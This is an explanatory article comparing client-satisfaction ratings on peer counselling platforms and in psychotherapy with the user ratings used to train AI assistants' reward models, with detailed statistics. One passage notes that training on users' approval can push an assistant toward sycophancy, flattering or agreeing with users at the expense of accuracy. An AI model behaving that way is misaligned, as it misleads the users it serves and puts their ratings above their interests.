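# Client-satisfaction ratings as a training and evaluation signal: evidence from peer counselling platforms and AI assistants

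## How session ratings are collected and how ratings train an AI model

A client-satisfaction rating is the score a person gives to a counselling session or to the counsellor who led it. Services that connect people in distress with volunteers by text chat collect many of these scores. Companies that build AI assistants collect similar ratings when a user taps a thumb or heart icon under a reply, and some train their models to get more of these taps. Ratings are convenient because a person can give one in a second and it is already a number. It is much less clear what the number measures, which depends partly on how the service collects it.

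### Two peer counselling platforms

On a peer counselling platform, volunteers without professional training support people by chat. The volunteer is the peer counsellor and the person seeking support is the client, though services use different terms. Much of the research uses records from two services, 7 Cups and Crisis Text Line.

7 Cups calls its clients "members" and its peer counsellors "listeners". New listeners must complete 30 to 60 minutes of training and an exam, according to *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah, Holt and colleagues, 2022). The training covers active listening, showing empathy, summarising people's concerns and asking guiding questions, according to *Metrics for Peer Counseling* (Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2023). A client starts a chat by sending a request, which any available listener can accept, so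 listeners can choose topics they know well or have lived through.

Clients can rate the listener from 1 (worst) to 5 (excellent) at any point during or after the chat, but rating is optional. Two research teams with several members in common describe the score differently. Shah and colleagues treat it as satisfaction with the conversation, while Wang and colleagues treat it as the client's view of the listener. A client who liked the listener but got nothing out of the conversation can give only one score to cover both.

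7 Cups also lets either party in a chat put a heart on any single message. The home screen shows a one-question mood check at most once an hour, and clients can fill in longer depression and anxiety questionnaires at most once every two weeks. Neither the mood check nor the questionnaires are tied to a particular chat.

Crisis Text Line is a non-profit that offers free support by text message around the clock. It calls its clients "texters" and its volunteers "crisis counselors". Its home page, *24/7 Free Confidential Mental Health Support*, reports 16 million conversations worldwide since 2013. Its volunteers train for longer than 7 Cups listeners do. *Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) reports 30 hours of online training, while a later recruitment notice, *Denver Volunteers* (Crisis Text Line, 2025), gives about 15. Salaried mental health professionals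 monitor the conversations as they happen. Volunteers choose their shifts, but the platform assigns conversations at random within each shift (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020, *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*). This prevents volunteers from waiting for easier clients, which 7 Cups listeners can in principle do.

When a conversation ends, the client automatically receives an invitation to a survey, unless the case required emergency services. In the version that Gould and colleagues analysed, the first question was "Did you find this conversation helpful?", answered yes or no. Clients who continued rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I feel my counselor was genuinely concerned for my well-being". They also marked whether they now felt less, the same or more hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal. The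 survey also included two short symptom scales, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety. Each has two questions and is scored from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Answering is voluntary on both platforms, and most sessions go unrated.

### Four things a rating might measure

A researcher who has only a star score might interpret it as a measure of any of four things. Two of these are satisfaction and rapport. Satisfaction is the client's own verdict on the session, which clients give directly through the star score and the "helpful" question. Rapport is the bond between client and counsellor and their agreement on what they are doing. Psychotherapy researchers call it the therapeutic alliance and measure it with dedicated scales. Crisis Text Line's question about genuine concern covers the bond but not the agreement.

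Counsellor skill concerns what the volunteer did, so an outsider can judge it from the transcript. Shah and colleagues had annotators label 14,797 listener messages from 734 conversations with 17 codes. Most of the codes come from motivational interviewing (MI), a style of counselling that works with the client's own reasons for change. A "reflection" restates something the client has said, as in "You feel dysphoric and it causes you suffering." A message such as "You need to go somewhere else and get a second opinion" is coded "direct", which marks it as inconsistent with MI. The coding also has errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.95 for open questions but only 0.42 for attempts to persuade.

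Outcome, the last of the four, is the change in the client's mood or symptoms, regardless of what the client thought of the chat.

Suppose someone who has felt low for several weeks opens a chat after a quarrel with a flatmate. The volunteer answers within seconds, says the flatmate is plainly in the wrong, describes a similar quarrel and tells the client to move out. The client logs off relieved and gives five stars, but ticks only "somewhat agree" when asked whether the volunteer was genuinely concerned, since half the talk was about the volunteer's flat. An MI coder reading the transcript finds orders, personal disclosures and almost no reflections, and marks the session as poor. The client's PHQ-2 score is 4 before the chat and 4 again two weeks later. Everyone filled in the forms correctly, yet the same session gets full marks for satisfaction, a fair mark for rapport and a bad one for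 skill, and the outcome measure shows no change.

That session is invented, but real answers to the Crisis Text Line survey show the same difference. Of the 85,877 clients in the study by Gould and colleagues, 86.5% found the conversation helpful and 27.6% felt less depressed at the end of it. About 24% left the second question blank. Among those who answered it, 36% felt less depressed, which is still far below 86.5%. A person can be glad of a conversation and feel just as depressed as before, and the survey went out minutes after the chat, too soon for most symptoms to change.

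Satisfaction and rapport are more closely related, but they don't always go together. In Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), 87% of clients found the conversation helpful and 86% agreed that the volunteer showed genuine concern, but these need not be the same clients. In Gould and colleagues' data, 34% of the clients who "somewhat disagreed" that their counsellor cared about them still called the conversation helpful.

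Researchers who use one measure in place of another tend to know they are doing so. Shah and colleagues chose satisfaction because alliance is hard to measure and satisfaction ratings were already available, and they describe satisfaction as only one of many possible indicators of alliance. They add that alliance predicts whether clients stay and change during counselling, but that it is uncertain whether it predicts lasting change. Anyone who infers lasting benefit from a star rating is therefore assuming both that satisfaction indicates alliance and that alliance predicts lasting change. Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2024), in *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations*, deliberately kept two of the measures separate, taking rapport from the client's survey answer and using a language model to label what the counsellor had written.

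### From human judgements to a reward model

People cannot read fast enough to score every reply an AI model writes during training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Meta that took about 10,000 steps with batches of 128 prompts. The model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, which makes about five million replies in total. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the replies.

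The usual raw material is the pairwise comparison. An annotator, working from written guidelines, reads a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for a reply instead of more text. Call the numbers for the two replies r1 and r2. The predicted chance that the annotator prefers reply 1 is then

P(reply 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

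Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Two replies with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A reply that leads by one point has a probability of 0.73, and one that leads by three points has a probability of 0.95. For every pair in the data, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If reply 1 leads by a point, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose reply 1 and 1.31 when the annotator chose reply 2. The procedure then adjusts the model so that the chosen reply scores a little higher and the rejected one a little lower. The adjustment is larger when the prediction was further off.

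The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change the prediction. Whatever the two replies have in common, such as a painful topic or a user in a bad temper, therefore cancels out.

A thumbs-up or a star score involves no second reply to compare, so the arithmetic is simpler. For a yes/no reaction, the reward model predicts P(thumbs-up) = sigmoid(r), and the penalty is again minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's actual reaction. For stars, the model predicts the number itself and training reduces the squared error, so a prediction of 4.2 for a session that earned 5 has a squared error of 0.64. Without a comparison, influences unrelated to the reply don't cancel out. If people in a good mood give more hearts, the ratings reflect their mood as well as the quality of the reply, and a reward model may learn to score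 highly whatever style of reply tends to appear in cheerful conversations.

Han and colleagues built a reward model of this simpler kind. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team assembled a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They oversampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the set. The 0 label covers users who disliked the reply, users who liked it and moved on, and users who never knew the heart was there. On 7 Cups, by contrast, a session without stars has no rating.

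With the reward model in place, the training of the assistant can begin. The assistant writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this would push the assistant toward any odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's replies drift from those of the original model:

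objective = average reward − β × (drift from the original model),

where β sets how strict the penalty is and the drift is a statistical distance called the KL divergence. Han and colleagues used a version in which the best of four candidate replies served as the example to learn from. They also used three reward models side by side. One predicted annotators' choices about helpfulness and carried a weight of 0.7, one predicted judgements of safety and carried 0.3, and the heart model carried 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the run. The heart model had a second job as an evaluation tool: the team averaged its scores over 10,000 fixed prompts to compare candidate assistants before release.

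Post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on bulk text, now draws on much more than human feedback, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly at Anthropic. It often includes synthetic examples that developers generate from a specification or "constitution", a document setting out how the model should behave. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model when a program confirms its answer, so no person has to judge the reply. Sharma and colleagues nonetheless describe human feedback as still central.

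### Where a client's rating and a paid label differ

The term "human feedback" covers procedures that have little in common. A client's star rating and a paid annotator's label differ in who judges, what they judge, what kind of scale they use and when they judge. The reactions of an assistant's users fall somewhere between the two.

| | Star rating on 7 Cups | Paid annotator's comparison | Love Reaction in Meta AI |
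|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The client, who took part | An outsider with written guidelines | The user, who took part |
| What they judge | A whole session, or the listener | One reply against another | One reply |
| Scale | Absolute, 1 to 5 | Comparative | Absolute, heart or no heart |
| When | During the chat or after it | On reading the two replies | During the chat, often near its end |

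Participants know things that a transcript doesn't show, such as whether the advice suited their life or the tone grated. But they also like to hear that they are right, so training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Han and colleagues instead criticize the use of annotators, who follow rules that researchers wrote and may not want what ordinary users want. That criticism is fair, but a company that replaces annotators with users changes what it measures, as well as getting a more representative group of judges. An annotator who checks a reply against guidelines is doing much the same work as the MI coders who labelled 7 Cups messages, and the result is closer to a skill score, while a heart from a user is closer to a measure of satisfaction.

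Whether people rate a whole conversation or a single reply, it can be hard to tell which messages helped. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 26 messages per Crisis Text Line conversation, and a single "yes, helpful" covers all of them without indicating which ones earned it. A heart is attached to one reply, but Han and colleagues noticed that people often use it to close a conversation on a warm note. In that case, the goodbye is credited for everything that came before it.

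An annotator compares two replies side by side, while a client on 7 Cups rates a single chat with one listener and has to compare it with whatever they expected, so one client's 4 may be another's 5. Wang and colleagues also found that ratings clustered at the top of the scale, as they do in product reviews, which makes it hard to tell a good session from a very good one.

The heart is the closest match between ratings on counselling platforms and in AI assistants, because participants on both 7 Cups and Meta AI attach it to a single message. Wang and colleagues left hearts out of their outcome measures because they knew of no earlier work on what hearts mean in peer counselling and suspected that they reflect shallow engagement. Han and colleagues, by contrast, chose hearts as their training signal, partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be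 active the following week. Being active the following week does not show whether the conversations helped those users.

All of these procedures collect ratings early. The annotator decides on the spot, Crisis Text Line sends its survey as the conversation closes, and Wang and colleagues counted a 7 Cups rating toward a session if it arrived within five days. At that point a client can report whether the talk felt worthwhile, but does not yet know whether they will make the phone call they promised to make or be sleeping better in a month.

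## What satisfaction questionnaires track in professional psychotherapy

Psychotherapy clinics treat people for weeks or months, so they can measure both clients' satisfaction and their improvement, and test how closely the two are related. The findings apply only partly to peer counselling, because a clinic's client usually answers several questions about a whole course of treatment, whereas a 7 Cups client gives a single score for a chat or a listener.

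### The CSQ-8

The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, or CSQ-8, is one of the most widely used satisfaction measures in mental health care and is available in about 50 languages. *Service and Treatment Factors as Predictors of Satisfaction with Mental Health Services* (Skar-Fröding, Clausen and colleagues, 2024) lists its eight questions. Four cover the quality of the service, whether it was the kind clients wanted, how far it met their needs and whether they would recommend it to a friend. The other four cover the amount of help, whether it helped clients deal with their problems, their overall satisfaction and whether they would come back. Each answer scores 1 to 4, for a total of 8 to 32. Only the question about dealing with problems is directly about whether anything changed for the client.

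The answers hang together closely. Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues (2022), in *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, gave the questionnaire to 338 outpatients at the end of treatment and calculated Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of questions. If the answers were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the separate variances and alpha would be 0. In the Norwegian data the separate variances add up to about 5.9, while the variance of the total is about 37. Pedersen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

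A high alpha shows that the eight questions measure the same thing, but not that they measure benefit. A client who adored the therapist but stayed just as depressed might tick 4 eight times, and one who recovered but resented how the clinic treated them might tick 2 eight times. Both sets of answers would raise alpha.

Very high consistency can also mean that the questions repeat each other. Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items*, kept only half the questions and still got an alpha of 0.92. Dropping another question, about coming back, made almost no difference. According to the 2022 study, a low total also reveals little about what went wrong. A third of the clients in that study used the free-text boxes the clinic had added for comments and suggestions.

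### Scores near the top of the scale

Most clients give high satisfaction scores, even to beginners. In *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy*, Hiltunen, Kocys and Perrin-Wallqvist (2013) studied trainee therapists at a Swedish university who began seeing clients after one term of theory. The 25 clients who returned the CSQ-8 gave an average score of 29.1 out of 32, with a median of 30. They answered anonymously by post, so they had little reason to flatter their therapists. Hiltunen and colleagues cite a typical average of about 27 from earlier research, and return rates that seldom exceed 40–50%.

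Clients can also give high satisfaction scores before treatment has had time to work. In *Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)*, Saraiya, Singal and colleagues (2025) tested a new therapy on six people who had both opioid use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The clients filled in the CSQ-8 after every session, and their average after the first was already 27.83, about four points below the maximum. The score therefore had little room to rise as they improved. Average PTSD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 80, fell from about 42 to about 13 by the end of treatment, while average satisfaction rose to 31.24 by session 12.

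Ratings dipped only at session 4, when clients began to revisit their traumatic memories in detail. This is distressing at first but central to the treatment. The dip may be chance, because there were only six clients and one dropped out at that session. But it illustrates how a useful session can be unpleasant, and so may get a low rating straight afterwards.

Scores bunch less tightly in some samples. The Norwegian outpatients in the 2022 study averaged 23.67, and although 32 was their most common score, only 10.4% gave it. In the validation studies that Pedersen and colleagues cite, 13% of Dutch clients and 20% of Spanish clients gave the maximum. A common rule of thumb is that 15% of people giving the maximum indicates a ceiling effect, meaning that too many people are at the top for the scale to tell them apart.

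Ratings carry less information when they bunch together. In information theory, an answer that a proportion p of people give carries −log2(p) bits of information, so rare answers carry more than common ones. On the overall-satisfaction question, the Norwegian clients split 6%, 23%, 39% and 32% from the lowest answer to the highest. The average answer carried about 1.8 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. At a hypothetical clinic where the split is 1%, 2%, 12% and 85%, the average answer carries about 0.75 bits, so the clinic needs more than twice as many ratings to collect the same amount of information. A top mark there carries only 0.23 bits and a bottom mark 6.6. Such ratings can help the clinic spot its few very unhappy clients, but it learns little about the rest from them. Bits measure only how varied the answers are, regardless of what the answers are about.

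*From Goals to Gains* (Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues, 2026) analysed a German sample of 645 clients treated by 105 trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The average CSQ-8 answer was 3.76 out of 4, equivalent to a total of about 30. Differences between therapists accounted for about 5% of the variation in symptom improvement and 0% of the variation in satisfaction, so a manager who ranked these therapists by satisfaction would have been ranking them on chance differences. The trainees worked in one clinic under regular supervision, and each had only about six clients in the sample, so the study could easily have missed small differences between them.

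### Satisfaction and symptom change

Pedersen and colleagues had symptom scores from before and after treatment for 323 of the clients in their 2022 study. They used the PHQ-4, a four-question scale much like the PHQ-2 and GAD-2 combined. More satisfied clients tended to improve more. The correlation between satisfaction and symptom change was −0.355. It is negative because the researchers subtracted the earlier symptom score from the later one, so a client who improved has a negative change.

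If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of that size would mean that about 62 of every 100 clients with above-average satisfaction also showed above-average improvement, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Satisfaction gives some information about improvement, but anyone who used it to pick out the clients who had improved most would often be wrong.

Other studies give similar or somewhat stronger results. The 2023 study, which used the four-question version, is the most favourable to the measure. According to the coding described in its text, satisfied clients were functioning better at work and at home after treatment, although the abstract associates satisfaction with "higher" impairment. Petkari and Pietschnig (2015), in *Associations of Quality of Life with Service Satisfaction in Psychotic Patients*, pooled 21 samples of people with psychosis and compared satisfaction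 with quality of life. In the table, a positive correlation always means that satisfied clients were doing better.

| Study | Clients | What satisfaction was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues, 2022 | 323 | Improvement in symptoms | 0.36 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 2023 | 433 | Improvement in symptoms | 0.46 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 2023 | 444 | Daily functioning after treatment | 0.53 |
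| Iovoli and colleagues | 645 | Fewer symptoms at the end | 0.30 |
| Petkari and Pietschnig | 5,337 | Quality of life | 0.30 |

Only the two rows on improvement compare satisfaction with change. The others compare it with the client's state at one point, and a client can end treatment with few symptoms because they started with few. Differences in starting symptoms explain little of the link in the German sample, where satisfaction correlated at only −0.08 with symptoms at the start. Iovoli and colleagues also looked at the personal goals that clients had set with their therapists. Of five kinds of goal, only progress on symptoms was associated with higher satisfaction when the researchers analysed all five together, which suggests that clients do take symptom relief into account.

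A short-stay service in Western Australia offers more support for satisfaction ratings. *Step-up, step-down mental health care service* reports that clients whose distress fell more gave higher ratings to all seven aspects of their stay that they were asked about. However, the questionnaire covered fewer than half of all stays, and the clients who completed it had stayed three days longer on average than those who did not.

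Several things could make these correlations misleading. In the Norwegian and German studies, the same person supplied both scores at the end of treatment, so a client in a good mood may have reported both fewer symptoms and more satisfaction. Therapists' ratings may have the same problem. In *Parent- and therapist-rated treatment satisfaction following routine child cognitive-behavioral therapy*, therapists were more satisfied when they judged the child less impaired after treatment (a correlation of −0.51 with impairment), but their satisfaction correlated more strongly with how cooperative they had found the parents (0.68). Ceiling effects lower the correlations instead, since a measure that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The data also leave out clients who quit early and never filled in the final forms, and there is no way to tell from the remaining scores how including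 them would change the correlations.

Even at face value, a correlation of 0.46 means that satisfaction and improvement share about 21% of their variance, and one of 0.30 means 9%. Some of the remaining variation in satisfaction probably reflects the service around the therapy. Skar-Fröding and colleagues followed 119 people with psychosis and found that satisfaction after 18 months was higher among those who had earlier received support with work or study, well-coordinated services and useful help from their family doctor. A therapist has limited control over these things. The study began with 325 people, and those who dropped out had reported worse coordination and less help from their doctors, so the final sample leaned toward people the system had served well.

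### Rapport and outcome

Researchers have studied rapport far more than satisfaction. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*. Many alliance scales follow the psychologist Edward Bordin, who distinguished agreement on the goals of therapy from agreement on the tasks. One typical item, "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare", is very close to the statement in Crisis Text Line's survey.

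The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). For therapy over the internet it was almost the same, at 0.275. Only 2% of the correlations were negative, even though the studies used 39 different alliance measures, the best established of which share less than half their variance. The effect is dependable but modest. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review of the field, puts it at 8% of the variation in outcomes.

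Researchers disagree about what the correlation means. A good alliance might help clients recover, but clients already recovering might also warm to their therapist, and people who trust others easily might both form better alliances and recover faster. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, describe this as a debate over whether the alliance is an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of something else that causes recovery.

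One way to make progress is to compare each client only with themselves, which removes stable differences such as a trusting temperament. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this for the first seven sessions of 5,350 clients from 17 studies. In simplified form, their model was

symptoms at the next session = b0 + b1 × alliance at this session + b2 × symptoms at this session.

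Each score is a distance from the client's own average, in units of that client's standard deviation. The coefficient b1 measures whether a better-than-usual alliance comes before lower-than-usual symptoms, allowing for how the client already felt. It was −0.065, so when the alliance was one standard deviation above the client's norm, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower. A matching model for the other direction gave −0.148, so clients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual left with a weaker alliance than usual.

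The two coefficients cover different time gaps, so it is unsafe to conclude that symptoms drive the alliance twice as strongly as the alliance drives symptoms. Clients usually reported symptoms at the start of a session and the alliance at the end, so the larger coefficient spans about 50 minutes and the smaller one about a week. Clients also supplied both scores, and nobody assigned them a good or bad alliance at random, so something else, such as a good week at work, could have improved both.

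Smaller studies have conflicting results. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, a 2026 trial, a stronger alliance predicted fewer symptoms in the next phase of treatment, but symptoms did not predict the later alliance. The analysis was exploratory and compared 86 people with each other, so temperament could still explain the result. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the review *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that the recent studies with the most frequent measurements found no effect of alliance on symptoms. In three analyses that did find a benefit, it came entirely from clients with a better alliance doing more of the exercises in which they faced their fears.

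Two findings suggest that the alliance is more than a by-product of improvement. In *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy*, alliance ratings taken after the first session of PTSD treatment, when there had been little time for improvement to create the alliance, predicted symptoms at the end, even after adjustment for symptoms at the start. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which differences between individual clients would not easily explain. Most likely, the alliance and improvement strengthen each other, with the alliance making a real but small contribution.

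Satisfaction may follow rapport more closely than outcomes do. *Responsible Relations*, a review of therapy conducted by text, found two studies that tested whether alliance predicted client satisfaction, and both found a strong effect. Most of the significant correlations in the review between alliance and improvement in the main symptoms were moderate. There are only two satisfaction studies, but text-based therapy is the branch of professional treatment closest to peer counselling by chat, and the result suggests that a reward model trained on satisfaction would learn a good deal about rapport.

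Timing may inflate rapport scores as well. Flückiger and colleagues describe a study of panic disorder by Weiss, Kivity and Huppert (2014), who measured the alliance before and after each session. It rose during sessions and fell back between them. A survey sent as the conversation closes would measure rapport near its peak.

### Agreement between client, therapist and observer

Therapists and clients often disagree about how much rapport they have, which suggests that rapport is not easy to observe. In *Therapeutic Alliance*, a study of adolescents and their therapists, the two groups gave almost identical average ratings. Yet the correlation between an adolescent's rating and their own therapist's was only 0.09 at the start and never rose above 0.24 over the following year. Equal averages can hide this disagreement. If one client gives 3 and another gives 5, while their therapists give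 5 and 3, both groups average 4 even though each client disagrees with their therapist.

Clients and therapists agree more closely in some settings. *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a pilot study of treatment for borderline personality disorder, reports a correlation of 0.52 between their ratings. *Therapist and client perspectives on the alliance* reports 0.54 on a similar index for traumatised adolescents and their therapists. The adolescents gave higher ratings on average, but their therapists tended to underestimate strong alliances and overestimate weak ones. Overestimating weak alliances is more worrying, because those therapists did not fully see how poorly some clients thought things were going.

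Clients' ratings can also miss problems. Flückiger and colleagues suggest that clients who see themselves as "too friendly" may report a strong alliance because it seems polite, and may hesitate to mention a breakdown in the relationship. Such breakdowns are common, and treatment may go less well when nobody repairs them. A therapist's rating can therefore add information even when it disagrees with the client's. In the PTSD study, clients' and therapists' ratings after the first session both predicted the outcome, but only the therapists' ratings were lower when the client had been dwelling more on the trauma.

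How much a rating reflects a particular session depends on the question asked. In *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal* (2026), clients and therapists in the Philippines rated both the alliance and the quality of individual sessions. About 83% of the variation in clients' alliance scores lay between people, so the score mostly reflected who was answering and changed little from one session to the next. For session quality, the figure was only 12%. Session-quality ratings also averaged well below the maximum, at 2.96 out of 5 from clients and 3.11 from therapists. Asking about the session itself seems to produce a score that changes with the session, although some of that variation must be noise.

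Outside observers are less influenced by politeness and loyalty, and Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 review found that the link between alliance and outcome holds across different raters' perspectives. But observers need training before they agree with each other. *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* tested an observer's version of a standard alliance scale and concluded that the training needed restructuring and the raters needed further calibration. Flückiger and colleagues argue that no single response can be coded as "alliance", because the alliance develops over the whole exchange. This makes it harder to rate than a reflection, which an MI coder can label in a single message.

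## Which counsellor behaviours go with high ratings on peer platforms

Researchers can count how often a volunteer reflects, praises or asks questions, and check whether clients give higher ratings to chats where the volunteer does so more often. Shah and colleagues did this for 63,012 rated chats on 7 Cups. That was too many to label by hand, so they used classifiers trained on the 734 chats that their annotators had coded.

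### Labelling the messages

Of the 17 codes, seven describe behaviour that MI encourages and two describe behaviour that it discourages. The other eight cover everything else, including greetings and sympathy. Warning, confronting and raising concerns each appeared in fewer than 50 of the 14,797 hand-labelled messages, so the team dropped those codes. The study therefore can't show how clients respond to confrontation.

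The team built the classifiers from a language model it had trained further on 120 million 7 Cups messages. Each code got its own yes/no classifier, because one message can carry several codes. For example, "Hi, how are you doing today?" is both an introduction and an open question. The team graded the classifiers by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages that should get a code and rarely applies the code wrongly. The classifiers averaged 0.725 when they were also given the previous message. They did best on open questions (0.943) and much worse on reflections (0.692), affirmations (0.624) and orders (0.523).

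Some of this error comes from the codes. The team considered agreement of about 0.7 between its annotators reasonable, but nine of the 17 codes fell short of that, with persuasion and reflection the lowest. Trained counsellors also struggle with such codes. For *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) hired 12 of them to label 17,261 sentences, some from Reddit users and some from professionals answering questions online. At first, the two counsellors who labelled each sentence chose the same code only 41% of the time. In the Reddit replies, they often confused affirmation (praise) with support (sympathy).

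Shah and colleagues also compared their classifiers with two human coders on 100 messages. Agreement was 0.734 between the two coders and 0.614 between the coders and the classifiers, so the classifiers' labels are somewhat worse than human labels, which were not very reliable themselves.

### The odds ratios

The team called a chat satisfactory if the client gave it 4 or 5 stars and unsatisfactory if the client gave it 1 to 3. By that rule 79% were satisfactory. They then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

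log(odds of a satisfactory rating) = b0 + b1 × reflections + b2 × affirmations + … + controls.

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a satisfactory rating, so a probability of 79% means odds of about 3.8 to 1. The controls were the client's age, the listener's age and the average rating the client had previously given.

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when a count goes up by one and everything else in the model stays the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. The odds ratio for reflections was 1.035, so one more reflection raises the odds from 3.80 to 3.94 and the probability from 79.2% to 79.7%. If each additional reflection had the same effect, ten more would raise the probability from 79.2% to about 84%.

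The table gives an example of each code, which the team paraphrased to protect users' privacy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

| Code | Status in MI | Example | Annotator agreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | Encouraged | "This is such a big step forward!" | 0.66 | 1.037* |
| Reflection | Encouraged | "You feel dysphoric and it causes you suffering." | 0.59 | 1.035* |
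| Persuasion with permission | Encouraged | "If I can make a suggestion, you should just ignore it" | 0.42 | 1.019* |
| Emphasising autonomy | Encouraged | "OK, this is your call." | 0.67 | 1.081 |
| Closed question | Encouraged | "Have you sought professional help with these triggers?" | 0.87 | 1.012 |
| Open question | Encouraged | "What brings you here today?" | 0.95 | 1.000 |
| Seeking collaboration | Encouraged | "May I ask what decisions do you feel bad about?" | 0.66 | 0.999 |
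| Direct | Discouraged | "You need to go somewhere else" | 0.67 | 1.019 |
| Inappropriate | Discouraged | "What are you wearing?" | 1.00 | 0.917* |
| Conclusion | Neither | "I'm ending our chat now." | 0.79 | 1.015 |
| Support | Neither | "I'm always here to help you." | 0.84 | 1.013 |
| Grounding | Neither | "Okay" | 0.83 | 1.008 |
| Personal disclosure | Neither | "I was like that a few years back." | 0.66 | 1.001 |
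| Introduction | Neither | "My name's John" | 0.88 | 1.000 |
| Chit-chat | Neither | "I wonder if we can fly one day." | 0.59 | 0.996 |
| Giving information | Neither | "There are some great meditation links on here." | 1.00 | 0.975 |
| Other | Neither | "Good" | 0.66 | Not listed |

Clients unsurprisingly like listeners who understand and praise them. The result for persuasion is less expected, because in MI the listener tries to draw the reasons for change out of the client. Persuasion falls under this code only if the listener asks permission first or stresses collaboration, but the quality of the advice doesn't matter, so telling a client to ignore a problem counts as much as urging them to eat something.

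Shah and colleagues conclude that behaviour consistent with MI better predicts satisfaction, but the table only partly supports this. Open questions and seeking collaboration are both consistent with MI, and neither had any link with ratings. Orders, which MI discourages, have the same odds ratio as persuasion with permission, but they are so rare and the classifier for them so poor that the estimate is unreliable. The only discouraged behaviour with a clear negative link is the inappropriate message, a code that the team added to cover abuse, excessive swearing and prying. Clients would dislike such messages, for example being asked what they are wearing, under any theory of counselling.

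Counting also treats good and bad examples of a code as equal. "Life is hard" counts as one reflection, and so does a longer reply telling a lonely client that some people make friends quickly, others don't, and adjusting takes time. The first repeats the client's mood, while the second offers a more hopeful way to see the situation. Listeners who stayed on 7 Cups for over a year used reflections less often as they gained experience. But when the team read a sample of their messages, the later reflections more often named a feeling the client had not put into words, so the quality of reflections may improve even as the count falls.

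### Clients' rating habits

The largest odds ratio in the model, 1.685, is for the client's own past average rating. A client whose past ratings averaged one star higher had 1.685 times the odds of giving a satisfactory rating this time. Starting from 79.2%, that raises the probability to about 86.5%.

The odds ratios of 1.685 and 1.035 use different units, so they don't show that a client's leniency matters far more than anything the listener does. The first is for a whole star on a scale of only 1 to 5, and the second is for a single message in chats that average about 89 messages. In the model, 15 extra reflections go with about the same change in the odds as one extra star.

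A fairer comparison would use the typical difference in past average rating between clients and the typical difference in number of reflections between chats. The paper reports neither, so its results don't show whether leniency matters more than reflections. If clients' past averages typically differed by 0.8 stars and chats by ten reflections, the odds ratios for those differences would be close, at 1.52 and 1.42. If chats typically differed by only three reflections, the odds ratio for reflections would drop to 1.11, and leniency would clearly matter more.

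A client may also have a high past average for reasons other than leniency, perhaps because they keep returning to an excellent listener or have problems that are easy to talk through. Even so, the result shows that a client's earlier ratings help predict the next one, whatever the listener writes.

### Raw counts and longer chats

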